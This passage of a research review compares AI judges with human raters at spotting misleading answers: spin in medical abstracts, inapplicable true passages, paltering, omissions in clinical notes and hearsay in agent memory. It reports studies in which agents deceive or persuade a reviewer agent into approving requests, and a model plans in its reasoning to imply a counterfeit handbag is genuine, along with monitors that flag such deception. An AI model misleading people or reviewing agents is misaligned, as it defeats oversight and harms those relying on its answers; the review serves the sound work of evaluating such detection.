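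Models that recognized spin when asked still gave spun abstracts better scores. Developers would probably get better preference labels by asking a judge, in the same prompt, to look for misleading content before it picks the better answer.

These numbers may not apply to today's judges and raters. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to give only a score, without reasoning. The people were clinicians and cancer researchers reading about their own field, and a paid rater with three minutes and no medical training might be affected far more. Nobody asked the experts whether each abstract contained spin, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 67%.

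The effect was also smaller on 150 other spun abstracts, from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. Spin added 1.99 points on average, and accuracy at detecting it fell to 60%. Telling the models their own verdicts no longer made any difference. No experts rated these abstracts, and GPT-4o may have removed the spin less thoroughly than Boutron's team did.

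In the third task, the models carried the spin into their plain-language summaries. Three models rated the treatment from the summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract was spun. Yun and colleagues did not test the summaries on lay readers, the intended audience.

### True statements that do not apply to the question

A true statement can also mislead by answering a different question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions. One type asks for a state's minimum wage on a certain date, such as California's on 1 January 2015. The accompanying passage correctly gives the wage for 1 January 2016, and that figure is among the wrong options. The model can also choose "insufficient information".

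Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters took the test. The results cover only questions that a model answered correctly without a passage. When given the true but inapplicable passage, the models switched to the wrong answer it suggested on 29.3% of these questions. When given a false passage that stated the same wrong figure for the right date, they switched on 75.4%.

As with spin, models that judged a passage correctly in one prompt did not reliably use that judgment in another. For 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether the true passage applied. The models correctly said that it did not in 62.4% of cases, although every passage openly stated its date, place or subject. On the questions they had judged correctly, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that passage.

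Adding a passage with the right answer reduced the share of questions on which the models followed the inapplicable passage to only 0.9%. This supports the advocates' advice to give judges the relevant documents. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages worked less well. It roughly halved wrong answers, mainly because the models chose "insufficient information" far more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the right passage was there. A judge given a similar instruction might avoid rewarding misleading answers by refusing to decide.

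In this study, pairs of annotators checked 150 of the questions and agreed that 149 followed the intended design. No people answered the questions under test conditions, so the study cannot show whether they would have been misled more or less than 29.3% of the time. The models were also fairly small and had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first.

Having documents to check against may protect an AI judge less when someone is arguing with it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent sought approval from another that held the relevant rules. The reviewing agent checked a proposal against a data-protection policy, code against a security policy, or a draft report against its registered plan. Each request contained a reason to refuse it.

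When the researchers told the first agent to persuade the reviewer without saying anything false, the approval rate rose by 17.7 percentage points, excluding conversations in which the agent broke that rule. When they told it to deceive the reviewer with false information, approval rose by 35.5 points. Part of both increases came from the set-up, because these agents could keep arguing after a refusal, whereas in the comparison runs the first decision was final. The reviewers approved requests that the information in front of them gave good grounds to reject, though persuasion without false claims can be fair in other cases. Smith and colleagues did not put the same requests to human reviewers.

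### Lay raters and an AI judge on the same replies

The paper by Liang and colleagues, which supplied the fund example, comes closest to the ordinary work of preference raters. Besides training assistants on human feedback, they ran two studies to check their AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, against people.

In the first study, 1,200 Americans recruited online judged an assistant's replies in 30 scenarios. Each person read a definition of one of four faults and decided whether one reply had it, so ten people judged each of the 30 replies for each fault. They typically took five minutes. The definition of paltering covered partial truths that mislead, so raters who read it knew that a true statement could count.

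| Fault | Agreement among raters (alpha) | Judge matched the majority | Judge's agreement with the majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 21 of 30 | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 21 of 30 | 0.39 |
| Vague wording | 0.03 | 25 of 30 | 0.21 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 27 of 30 | 0.80 |

The judge did well on unverified claims, which a reader can often spot in the reply itself. Paltering is harder to detect because it depends on what the assistant knew and left out. The judge matched the majority on 70% of the 30 paltering replies, but with so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

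The raters saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply. In many scenarios the assistant also had private information, such as the fund's high risk, and the raters couldn't know what it had withheld. Their low agreement on paltering therefore doesn't show that people are bad at recognizing it.

Neither the judge's published instructions, which list the four definitions, nor the description of the human study specifies whether the judge received the private information that the human raters lacked. If it did, it may have been right in some of the nine disagreements over paltering because it knew more than the raters. Otherwise, both the judge and the raters were partly guessing. In either case, the scoring counted every disagreement as the judge's error.

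The majority was also an unreliable standard. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable a group's average becomes as it adds raters. For ten raters with an agreement of 0.11, it gives 10 × 0.11 / (1 + 9 × 0.11), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect. A second panel of ten would often have reached a different majority on the same reply. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average American's opinion of each reply would sometimes have disagreed with the first panel.

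Liang and colleagues also report that the judge agreed perfectly with people (a kappa of 1) on replies where at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another. They do not say how many replies met that threshold, but their other figures limit the number to between two and 21. The judge disagreed with the majority about paltering on nine of the 30 replies, which leaves at most 21, and there must have been at least two because kappa can equal 1 only if both verdicts occur. If every rater had tossed a coin, about three of the 30 replies would have reached 80% agreement by chance. A judge that also tossed a coin would match three such verdicts one time in eight.

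Even with a larger group, we would learn little from the result about misleading but true replies, because the replies on which nearly everyone agrees mostly have obvious faults or none.

In the second study, another 300 people saw the judge's verdict and its reasoning before saying whether they agreed. This time, for all four faults, at least six of the ten people assigned to each reply accepted the judge's verdict. Individuals accepted its verdicts on paltering 92% of the time.

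Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced people. The reasoning may have helped readers recognize an omission for themselves, or it may simply have persuaded them. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to show some people a well-argued case for the opposite verdict. If people accepted that case just as readily, their agreement would not be evidence of who was right. Some participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected, which suggests that many people would accept it.

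### When people agree about deception

Other studies found much higher agreement among people who labeled deception. *AI-LieDar* (2024), an early test of whether AI agents stay truthful when lying would help them reach a goal, gave three graduate students everything that either party to a conversation knew, along with definitions and examples of concealment and equivocation. Across 120 conversations, pairs of students gave exactly the same label 73% of the time on average. The AI evaluator matched the students' majority label 85% of the time.

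For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in AI deception labeled 600 scenarios. They read both the model's reasoning and its response, looking for invented facts, omitted risks, and vague framing that hid a problem. Their agreement with each other on the responses (kappa) was 0.84 overall but 0.55 for scenarios about education.

Two studies of AI agents interacting with one another found similar levels of agreement among human annotators. *Lies We Can See* (2026) examined 48 records of agents that could deceive through both words and actions, and its annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.79. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators labeled how an agent with private information had behaved in 24 runs of a game, and agreed with an alpha of 0.71.

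| Study | What the people saw | Agreement among people | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, paltering | Question and reply | Alpha 0.11 | Kappa 0.39 with the majority |
| *AI-LieDar* | Full conversation and all hidden details | 73% exact match | 85% match with the majority |
| *DECOR* | Model's reasoning and response | Kappa 0.84 | – |
| *Lies We Can See* | Record of the agents' behavior | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.71 |
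| *Four Bridges* | Agent's behavior in the game | Alpha 0.71 | Kappa 0.67 for one annotator, 0.95 for another |

The pattern fits the idea that people disagree about paltering mostly when they lack the facts, but it doesn't prove it, because these studies differ in other ways. The annotators with more information were also better trained, and some of them were labeling outright lies, which are easier to agree on. The studies also used different measures, and the 73% isn't corrected for chance. A cleaner test would repeat the study of 1,200 people and show half of them the assistant's private information.

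The last two columns are agreement scores, which don't measure whether people or models are better at the task. *Lies We Can See* still treats the small gap between 0.79 and 0.71 as a reason to replace human annotators with the judge. In *Four Bridges*, one annotator agreed almost perfectly with the AI classifier, while the three people agreed only moderately with one another. The classifier and this annotator may both have been right, or they may have interpreted the rules the same way. With only 24 runs, their agreement could also be due to chance.

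### Annotators who knew that true statements can deceive

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators instructions that are unusually relevant to this question. A response counted as deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, even when each statement in it was technically true. A response could mislead by leaving out something important or presenting only one side. The 22 annotators were student volunteers who had completed two tutorials with worked examples.

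One response in the study illustrates this definition. A model had to write a product description that would make customers think a counterfeit luxury item, such as a handbag, was genuine. It proposed describing the item's appearance and materials without naming any brand, so every sentence could be true. In its reasoning, it noted that this would imply authenticity without asserting it.

An AI monitor, GPT-5-Nano, judged the same responses and flagged 89% of those that a majority of annotators called deceptive and 11% of those that a majority called non-deceptive. The published scores imply that the majority label was "deceptive" for about two thirds of the responses, and that the monitor agreed with the majority labels at a kappa of roughly 0.75, far higher than o3-mini's 0.39 on paltering.

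Several features of the study made agreement easier. Both the annotators and the monitor could read the model's private reasoning, where it sometimes described its plan to mislead. Customers never see this reasoning, and neither do most preference raters. Asad and colleagues also dropped the responses that annotators had marked "unclear", which were presumably the hardest. Many of the responses came from models told to give a false answer, and they report no separate figure for responses that misled with true statements alone.

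The monitor and the annotators had slightly different information and rules. The monitor received a reference answer, such as the honest thing to do in the scenario, which is not among the materials listed for the annotators. It also had to find evidence that the model was deliberately misleading someone, whereas the annotators were told not to guess at intentions. A response that misled by accident should therefore have counted as deceptive for the annotators but not for the monitor. Asad and colleagues don't report how closely the annotators agreed with one another, so readers can't tell whether the monitor agreed with them just as closely.

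The researchers also gave 600 responses to three other AI judges, with the same documents and instructions. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from a kappa of 0.39 (GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 0.80 (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5). Much of the disagreement between GPT-5-Nano and Gemini arose because GPT-5-Nano flagged responses more readily. It had flagged about half of the 600, while the published scores imply that Gemini flagged about a quarter, nearly all of which GPT-5-Nano had also flagged.

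A developer who replaced GPT-5-Nano with Gemini as the judge would halve the reported rate of deception without any change in the assistant. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because the 600 responses have no independent labels. Gemini may have missed many deceptive responses, or GPT-5-Nano may have wrongly flagged many others.

Asad and colleagues also tested which deceptive responses appeal to people. Models rated how firmly they could defend each of their answers if challenged and, separately, how likely it was to be correct. Annotators then read pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt, without seeing these ratings, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. In 37 of 47 comparisons (the paper gives 78%), they chose the response that the model had rated as more defensible.

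The 47 comparisons exclude four in which the annotator found both responses equally convincing and 13 in which the model had reported the same firmness for both. Each pair compared a response from an ordinary version of Qwen3-32B with one from a version trained to give unethical answers, and the two versions may have differed in style in ways unrelated to firmness. The most important limitation for comparing people with AI judges is that no AI judge evaluated the same pairs. The result shows that human preferences can favor the more firmly defensible of two deceptive answers, but an AI judge might have picked the same answers.

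A model's own stated odds of being correct can also be used to detect deception, without a separate judge. When the models had not been told to give false answers, Qwen3-32B gave its deceptive responses lower odds of being correct than its honest ones. Using these odds as a suspicion score gave an area under the detection curve of 0.88 on one set of scenarios and 0.86 on another. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the areas were 0.72 and 0.83. The monitor's flags determined which responses counted as deceptive, so any mistakes it made also affect these figures. The method may also work poorly for misleading truths, because a model could honestly rate an answer made up of true sentences as correct.

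### The comparison still to be made

These studies partly support both advocates and critics of AI judges. A judge given a clear definition and the relevant facts can agree closely with careful human annotators. But at least some models rate misleading text too generously even when they can recognize it, and on medical abstracts they did so more than experts did. This counts against using an AI judge with only a general prompt about quality.

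None of the studies measured detection and false-alarm rates for both people and models on the same items, with the same documents and an answer key that came from neither group. The medical study had suitable texts and independent labels, but only the models had to identify which abstracts contained spin. In *Confidently Deceptive*, both people and models flagged responses, but the people's verdicts also served as the answer key.

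Researchers could fill part of this gap cheaply by asking clinicians, paid raters and current models the spin question about the same 60 abstracts. They would need several people per abstract, and preferably more abstracts. Only 30 of the abstracts are spun, so a grader that detects 80% of them and one that detects 90% would differ by only three abstracts.

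## Whether judges grasp what is implied and notice what is left out

A judge must take three steps to see that the fund pitch is misleading. It must work out that a customer would conclude from the pitch that the fund is fairly safe. It must find the missing fact, the fund's high risk, either in the seller's instructions or in what it already knows. Then it must recognize that this fact contradicts the customer's conclusion. A judge that fails at any step will approve the pitch. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, and AI judges have done worst at finding what is missing.

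### Working out what a reader will conclude

What a sentence conveys depends on the situation, so a good test of inference keeps the words fixed and changes the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with everyday questions. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model chooses among five interpretations, including "Please close the window", "You should put on a jacket" and a literal wish to know whether the host is cold. The wrong options would make sense in other situations.

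Arai and Ren had GPT-4o write most of the material. They recruited 62 people to answer the items and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five people agreed. On a subset of 400 hard items, people chose the agreed interpretation about 89% of the time, while most of the twelve models scored close to 60%. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models with 67%, and the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, got 45%. Requiring models to explain their reasoning before answering made little difference.

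The way Arai and Ren selected the items exaggerates the gap. They classed some items as hard because models had disagreed with people about them, which lowers the models' scores. At least four in five people had agreed on every item, so the human average could hardly have fallen below 80%. On the full set of items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

The models' mistakes may matter more for judging than their scores. The models often read too much into a remark, whereas critics of AI judges expect them to read too literally. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A judge that made this kind of mistake would find insinuations in harmless answers and wrongly flag them as misleading. Arai and Ren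 tried prompts that told models to be cautious, to assume good intentions or to reason as a cooperative listener would. These helped small models a lot, raising GPT-5 Nano from 41% to as much as 73% on the full set, but did little for large ones.

In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models draw an implicature and whether they drop it when the speaker cancels it. Their 271 items come from news articles, telephone calls and dialogues written by researchers. The models judged whether the implied statement was true, while people rated how likely it was.

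| What the item tests | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A link implied between sentences in a news article | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| A hint in a written dialogue | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| A hint in a real telephone call | 0.78 | 0.60 |

On the telephone calls, every other large model in the comparison did worse than chance. The hints in these calls depend heavily on the situation, as when a caller says "We're close to the golf course" to mean that the family golfs near home.

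The perfect score on "some" may not reflect any understanding of what the speaker implied. In one item, a speaker says "Some places nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked models whether such implied statements were true without showing them the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" item right. With no remark to interpret, they must have relied on prior knowledge or on a tendency to accept statements that begin with "not all", most of which are true. They could be doing the same when the remark is present.

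Prior knowledge could mislead a judge of the fund pitch too. A judge asked whether a customer would think the fund is safe might say no because it knows that funds are risky, without considering what the pitch suggests to someone who doesn't know this. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question with the pitch removed, or with a version that discloses the risk, and seeing whether the judge's answer changes.

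A judge that misses when a speaker cancels an implicature can flag honest answers as misleading. It would do so with "The fund has demonstrated strong returns, but it could lose half its value in a year" if it ignored the second half. In 72% of the telephone-call items, people drew the implicature and then believed it less after the speaker cancelled it. The best model did so in 40%. GPT-5.4's judgment stayed the same after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but changed correctly in only 32% of items where the speaker cancelled or strengthened the implicature.

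The figures for people and models aren't strictly comparable. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues credited people with drawing an implicature if, on average, they rated it above their own usual rating, while a model had to be more likely to answer "true" than "false". They also measured the GPT models' confidence from only ten answers per item. A model that answered "true" ten times both before and after a cancellation counted as unchanged, even if its probability of answering "true" had fallen slightly.

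Larger models have generally performed closer to people. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked 51 people to sort 30 messages to a chatbot by whether the user mainly wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. "I don't know how to start this assignment", for example, is an indirect request for guidance. GPT-4o matched the most common human label on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, and GPT-3.5 and two small open models on 10 to 16. Guessing would match about 10. All of these models are now old, and the researchers wrote the messages to fit the categories. In *DRInQ*, larger models also beat the smallest one, but most of the leading models at the time scored about the same. Even GPT-5.4 is now several versions out of date, so the gap between people and today's models may be smaller.

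### Finding a deleted line

A judge that understands what an answer implies still has to find the fact that makes the implication false. In the simplest case, the judge can compare a shortened copy with the complete original. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing.

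Fu and colleagues tested how well 14 models find deletions in material such as poems and code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%. In a reverse test, three of the models had to find lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores were 57% lower on average when they had to find deletions.

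Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind these models. At each position in a text, a transformer calculates how much to draw on the text at other positions. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position to draw on. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 36% to 52%.

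The result fits the attention theory but doesn't prove it. The markers also showed how many gaps there were and where, which would help any reader, including a person. The insertion test may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to attention, since a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without seeing the original.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for judging because a misleading answer may omit only one fact. Reasoning before answering raised two models' scores by only about 8%, though it added an average of about 8,000 tokens per document.

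The models in this test all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. An AI agent today could do the task by writing and running a short program that compares two documents line by line. But such a program can't find a missing fact that an answer might have expressed in many ways.

### Missing facts in medical notes

AI scribes draft medical notes from recorded consultations. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight staged consultations and found that omissions were the most common errors. A note that leaves out an allergy can be true in every sentence and still lead the next doctor to think the patient has none.

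*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI judges notice such gaps when they have the full transcript. The researchers needed complete notes to compare with incomplete ones. Public collections contain notes by clinicians, but when the researchers checked 98 of them against the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 11 and 7 per note. Using those notes as the standard would have penalized judges for correct answers.

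Fox and colleagues therefore worked from the transcripts. They had a language model list the facts in each consultation without seeing the note, had other models check the list, and used it to correct the note. The same procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had already listed for a set of consultations. The researchers then removed one fact from each of 298 copies of the corrected notes, and added or altered one thing in each of another 202. The main evaluation used 293 of the omissions, all 202 additions and alterations, and 112 corrected notes.

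Facts were hard to remove from the medical notes because many were repeated. About a third appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the checks. In the final set of 293 notes, the fact is completely gone from 150, survives as a fragment in 86, and is still stated elsewhere in 57, usually under a different heading. The researchers rated 151 of the 293 omissions as critical. The rest would often not mislead anyone, since a good short note leaves some things out.

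Fox and colleagues built eight judges from the same GPT-family model by varying three choices. They told half the judges to check only that the transcript supported the note, and the other half to check also that nothing important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They asked each judge either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its corrected original, with ties counting half. For example, one judge scored the faulty note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged single notes.

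| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
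| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was good at distinguishing original notes from those with added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94), but poor at distinguishing them from notes with omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The omission scores of the four support-only judges deserve less weight, because those judges were told to check only what the note contains. But the judges that were also told to look for missing information still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

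In practice, a judge sees one note and has no perfect version to compare it with. Two of the completeness judges flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also about a third of the corrected notes. The others flagged few notes of either kind. No threshold would have let the judges separate the two kinds well, as the area under the detection curve never exceeded 0.575.

The best judge did somewhat better when the fact was missing from the whole note (0.69) than when the note still stated it elsewhere (0.53). Fox and colleagues also repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of these Gemini judges detected about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%, which no design had achieved with the GPT model. The weakness therefore isn't limited to one company's models, but its severity varies.

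### Remedies that mostly made judges more suspicious

Asking a judge to look for omissions can make it flag more texts, including sound ones. Fox and colleagues tried this on medical texts in which physicians had labelled errors, none of them omissions. Telling the judge to check that the text was complete raised its detection rate for ordinary errors from 88% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The area under the curve stayed at about 0.8, so the judge was no better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

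One change of wording helped a little. Fox and colleagues tested a judge they already used in commercial work, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

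Asking the judge eight times raised its paired discrimination on omissions by 0.01 to 0.05. Repeating the question averages out random errors, but it helps little if the judge overlooks the same fact each time.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt and rewrites it based on a written account of the prompt's mistakes. In the main search, GEPA improved the best judge on the notes used to select prompts, but on 47 new consultations it raised paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

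Fox and colleagues explain these failures much as Fu and colleagues do. A judge can quote and check a false statement, but it has no passage to look up when asked whether anything is missing. Marking the gaps would not solve the problem here, because anyone who could mark them would already know what was missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy that worked best replaces one open question with many narrow ones. For the fund pitch, the judge would first list the facts in the seller's instructions, such as the returns, the high risk and the opaque strategies, and then check whether the pitch conveys each one.

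Fox and colleagues built a series of model calls to do this. The first lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, so the note can't influence the list. The second removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The third checks whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and another rechecks those that seem absent. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

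A second version needs only one call. Its prompt, which GEPA produced in an early search, tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note. The prompt did poorly at first because the researchers had turned off reasoning and capped the answer at 1,024 tokens, which left the judge no room to follow it. When they later allowed reasoning and up to 12,000 tokens, the same prompt detected more omissions than any other method at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

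| Method | Omissions detected | Critical omissions detected | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One call with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

The best ordinary judge detected 8.3% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, so both methods are a large improvement, though they still miss most omissions. Their false-alarm rates are based on only three and seven wrongly flagged notes out of 112, and the researchers settled on both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

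If one answer in ten misleads by omission and these rates carry over, then among 1,000 answers the separate calls would flag about 25 misleading answers and 24 sound ones, while the single call would flag about 37 misleading answers and 56 sound ones. Training directly on either set of flags would penalize many sound answers, although a developer could have people review the flagged answers first.

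Much of the benefit came from requiring a verdict on each fact. On the 47 new consultations, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and requiring a verdict on every fact raised it to 0.79. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because a typical list had about 38 facts and one missing fact barely changes the average. Using the same verdicts, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

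The eight original judges could not reason before answering, which seriously limits the main result because many developers would let a judge reason first. Reasoning raised the ordinary judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67. Adding the list of facts raised it to 0.70, still below the 0.79 for separate verdicts without reasoning. Reasoning did not narrow the gap between omissions and additions, because the judges also got better at spotting additions.

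A judge that only counts missing facts will tend to overlook a false addition, because the addition doesn't remove any fact from the note. A developer would need another judge for false statements. Of the 57 notes that still stated the removed fact elsewhere, the separate calls flagged none and the single call flagged four, though some of the 57 might not mislead a reader who reads to the end.

A check for missing facts may also fail against paltering (misleading with true statements). A judge that checks only whether a fund's pitch mentions risk could approve "every investment carries some risk". To catch this, the list of required facts would need a specific entry, such as "this fund is riskier than most". Even then, the method doesn't test what the reader will conclude. It relies on how important each fact was rated before the judge saw the answer.

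### Real notes and possible bias

Results on planted omissions were a poor guide to performance on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission confirmed by an earlier review. The single call flagged 85% of those 87 notes, but also 44% of the rest. The separate calls flagged 52% of the 87 and 22% of the rest. Real notes leave out many facts at once, often legitimately, and the review may have missed omissions in some of the notes it counted as sound.

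After the researchers made its threshold stricter, the single call detected 32% with a false alarm rate of 5%. The best ordinary judge, at its original threshold, detected 30% with a false alarm rate of 10%. So the single call's advantage on real notes was mainly its lower false alarm rate.

The separate calls resemble the procedure that created the test notes, so the method may have had an unfair advantage. To address this, Fox and colleagues tried a simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts and another model to list the facts. It still distinguished omissions well, with a paired discrimination of 0.82 on the full set. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the separate calls and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which method had produced which verdict. The physician agreed with the separate calls on all ten, but was one of the paper's authors.

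Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems and has a commercial interest in such methods. However, the study reports a poor result for the company's existing judge, which scored only 0.52 on omissions. The researchers have released the test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

### What physicians catch

The judges' weakness on omissions is a reason to keep human raters only if people don't also find omissions much harder to spot than false statements. Fox and colleagues compared their judges with physicians in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, without testing people on the notes from their own study. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

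PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies went out. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately correct the errors, so five to seven (25% to 35%) did.

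The physicians seem to have been about equally poor at catching factual errors and omissions, whereas the AI judges were much worse at catching omissions. But there were only four faulty drafts, so an unusually obvious omission or an unusually subtle factual error could have produced that result. The physicians were also editing replies to send and had no full source document to check them against, while the judges had a transcript and only had to give a verdict. Physicians may rewrite a sound draft just to improve its tone, so their edits can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate comparable to the judges'.

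For the same reasons, comparing the physicians' 25% to 35% with the best AI method's 37% doesn't show which is better. Other studies that Fox and colleagues collected found human detection rates as high as 92%, depending on the task and on whether people had the source. The physicians' rates are an even weaker guide to how preference raters would do, since most preference raters have neither medical training nor a patient waiting for the reply.

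### Seeing that the gap matters

A judge can have both the source and the answer and still not see that the difference between them would mislead someone. Similarly, models that recognized spin in medical abstracts still gave the treatments better ratings. In an example from *FACTWASH*, the study of hearsay in AI systems' saved notes, someone tells a system "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. The promotion may be real, but the note presents a rumor as an established fact, and another AI agent that reads it gives Alice access to restricted files.

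Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 44 real notes, 20 of them misleading. It caught only six of the misleading notes, apparently because it checked only whether each note kept the main claim. It raised no false alarms on the other 24. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, caught half of the misleading notes and raised about one false alarm.

A simple program that looks for dropped words of doubt or attribution caught 19 of the 20, but wrongly flagged about seven sound notes. The judges caught fewer of the 20 than the program did, but wrongly flagged far fewer sound notes.

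On 46 notes with deliberately unusual phrasing, the order reversed and Haiku did better than the program. It caught 24 of the 26 misleading notes, while the program caught 15, and neither raised a false alarm. The program could find only the expressions on its list, but Haiku could recognize unfamiliar ways of marking a rumor. Haiku had more trouble with real notes that read smoothly and seemed plausible, which readers are also most likely to trust.

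These samples are small. The judge detected six out of 20 on real notes, so its true detection rate there could plausibly lie between 15% and 52%. The paper's author alone supplied all the labels, and changed 12 of 40 labels when relabeling notes from another part of the study.

*FACTWASH* also tested a narrower task, somewhat like checking one fact at a time. A model read a single sentence, decided whether it expressed doubt or attributed the claim to someone, and quoted the words that showed this. At about the same precision as the word list, the model found more of the sentences expressing doubt (79% compared with 62%) and more of those with an attribution (60% compared with 45%). But when the model could add flags to real notes that the program had passed, it caught no more misleading notes, and all three flags it added were wrong.

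## Whether confident and long answers sway models more than people

A judge that understands an answer and has the missing fact may still prefer the misleading version because of how it is written. The misleading answer about the fund is direct: "The fund has demonstrated strong returns." An honest assistant might instead write, "The fund has demonstrated strong returns, but it could lose much of its value, and I can't tell you exactly how it invests."

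The added words correct the customer's false impression, but they also make the answer longer and less confident, since "could" and "I can't tell you exactly" are hedges (wording that marks a claim as uncertain or limited). A grader that takes marks off for hedges or length will tend to choose the misleading answer. Rewarding every hedge would do no better, because the grader would then approve "every investment carries some risk".

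Most of the research covers hedges about the speaker's own knowledge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Only some of it covers hedges about the world, such as "the fund could lose value", so the research applies somewhat indirectly to the fund answer.

### Hedged answers marked against an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) is the most direct comparison with people, but it is now of historical interest because its AI judges date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made two more versions of each, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge. Neither phrase changed whether the answer was correct. Five AI judges were given the reference answers and marked every version as correct or incorrect.

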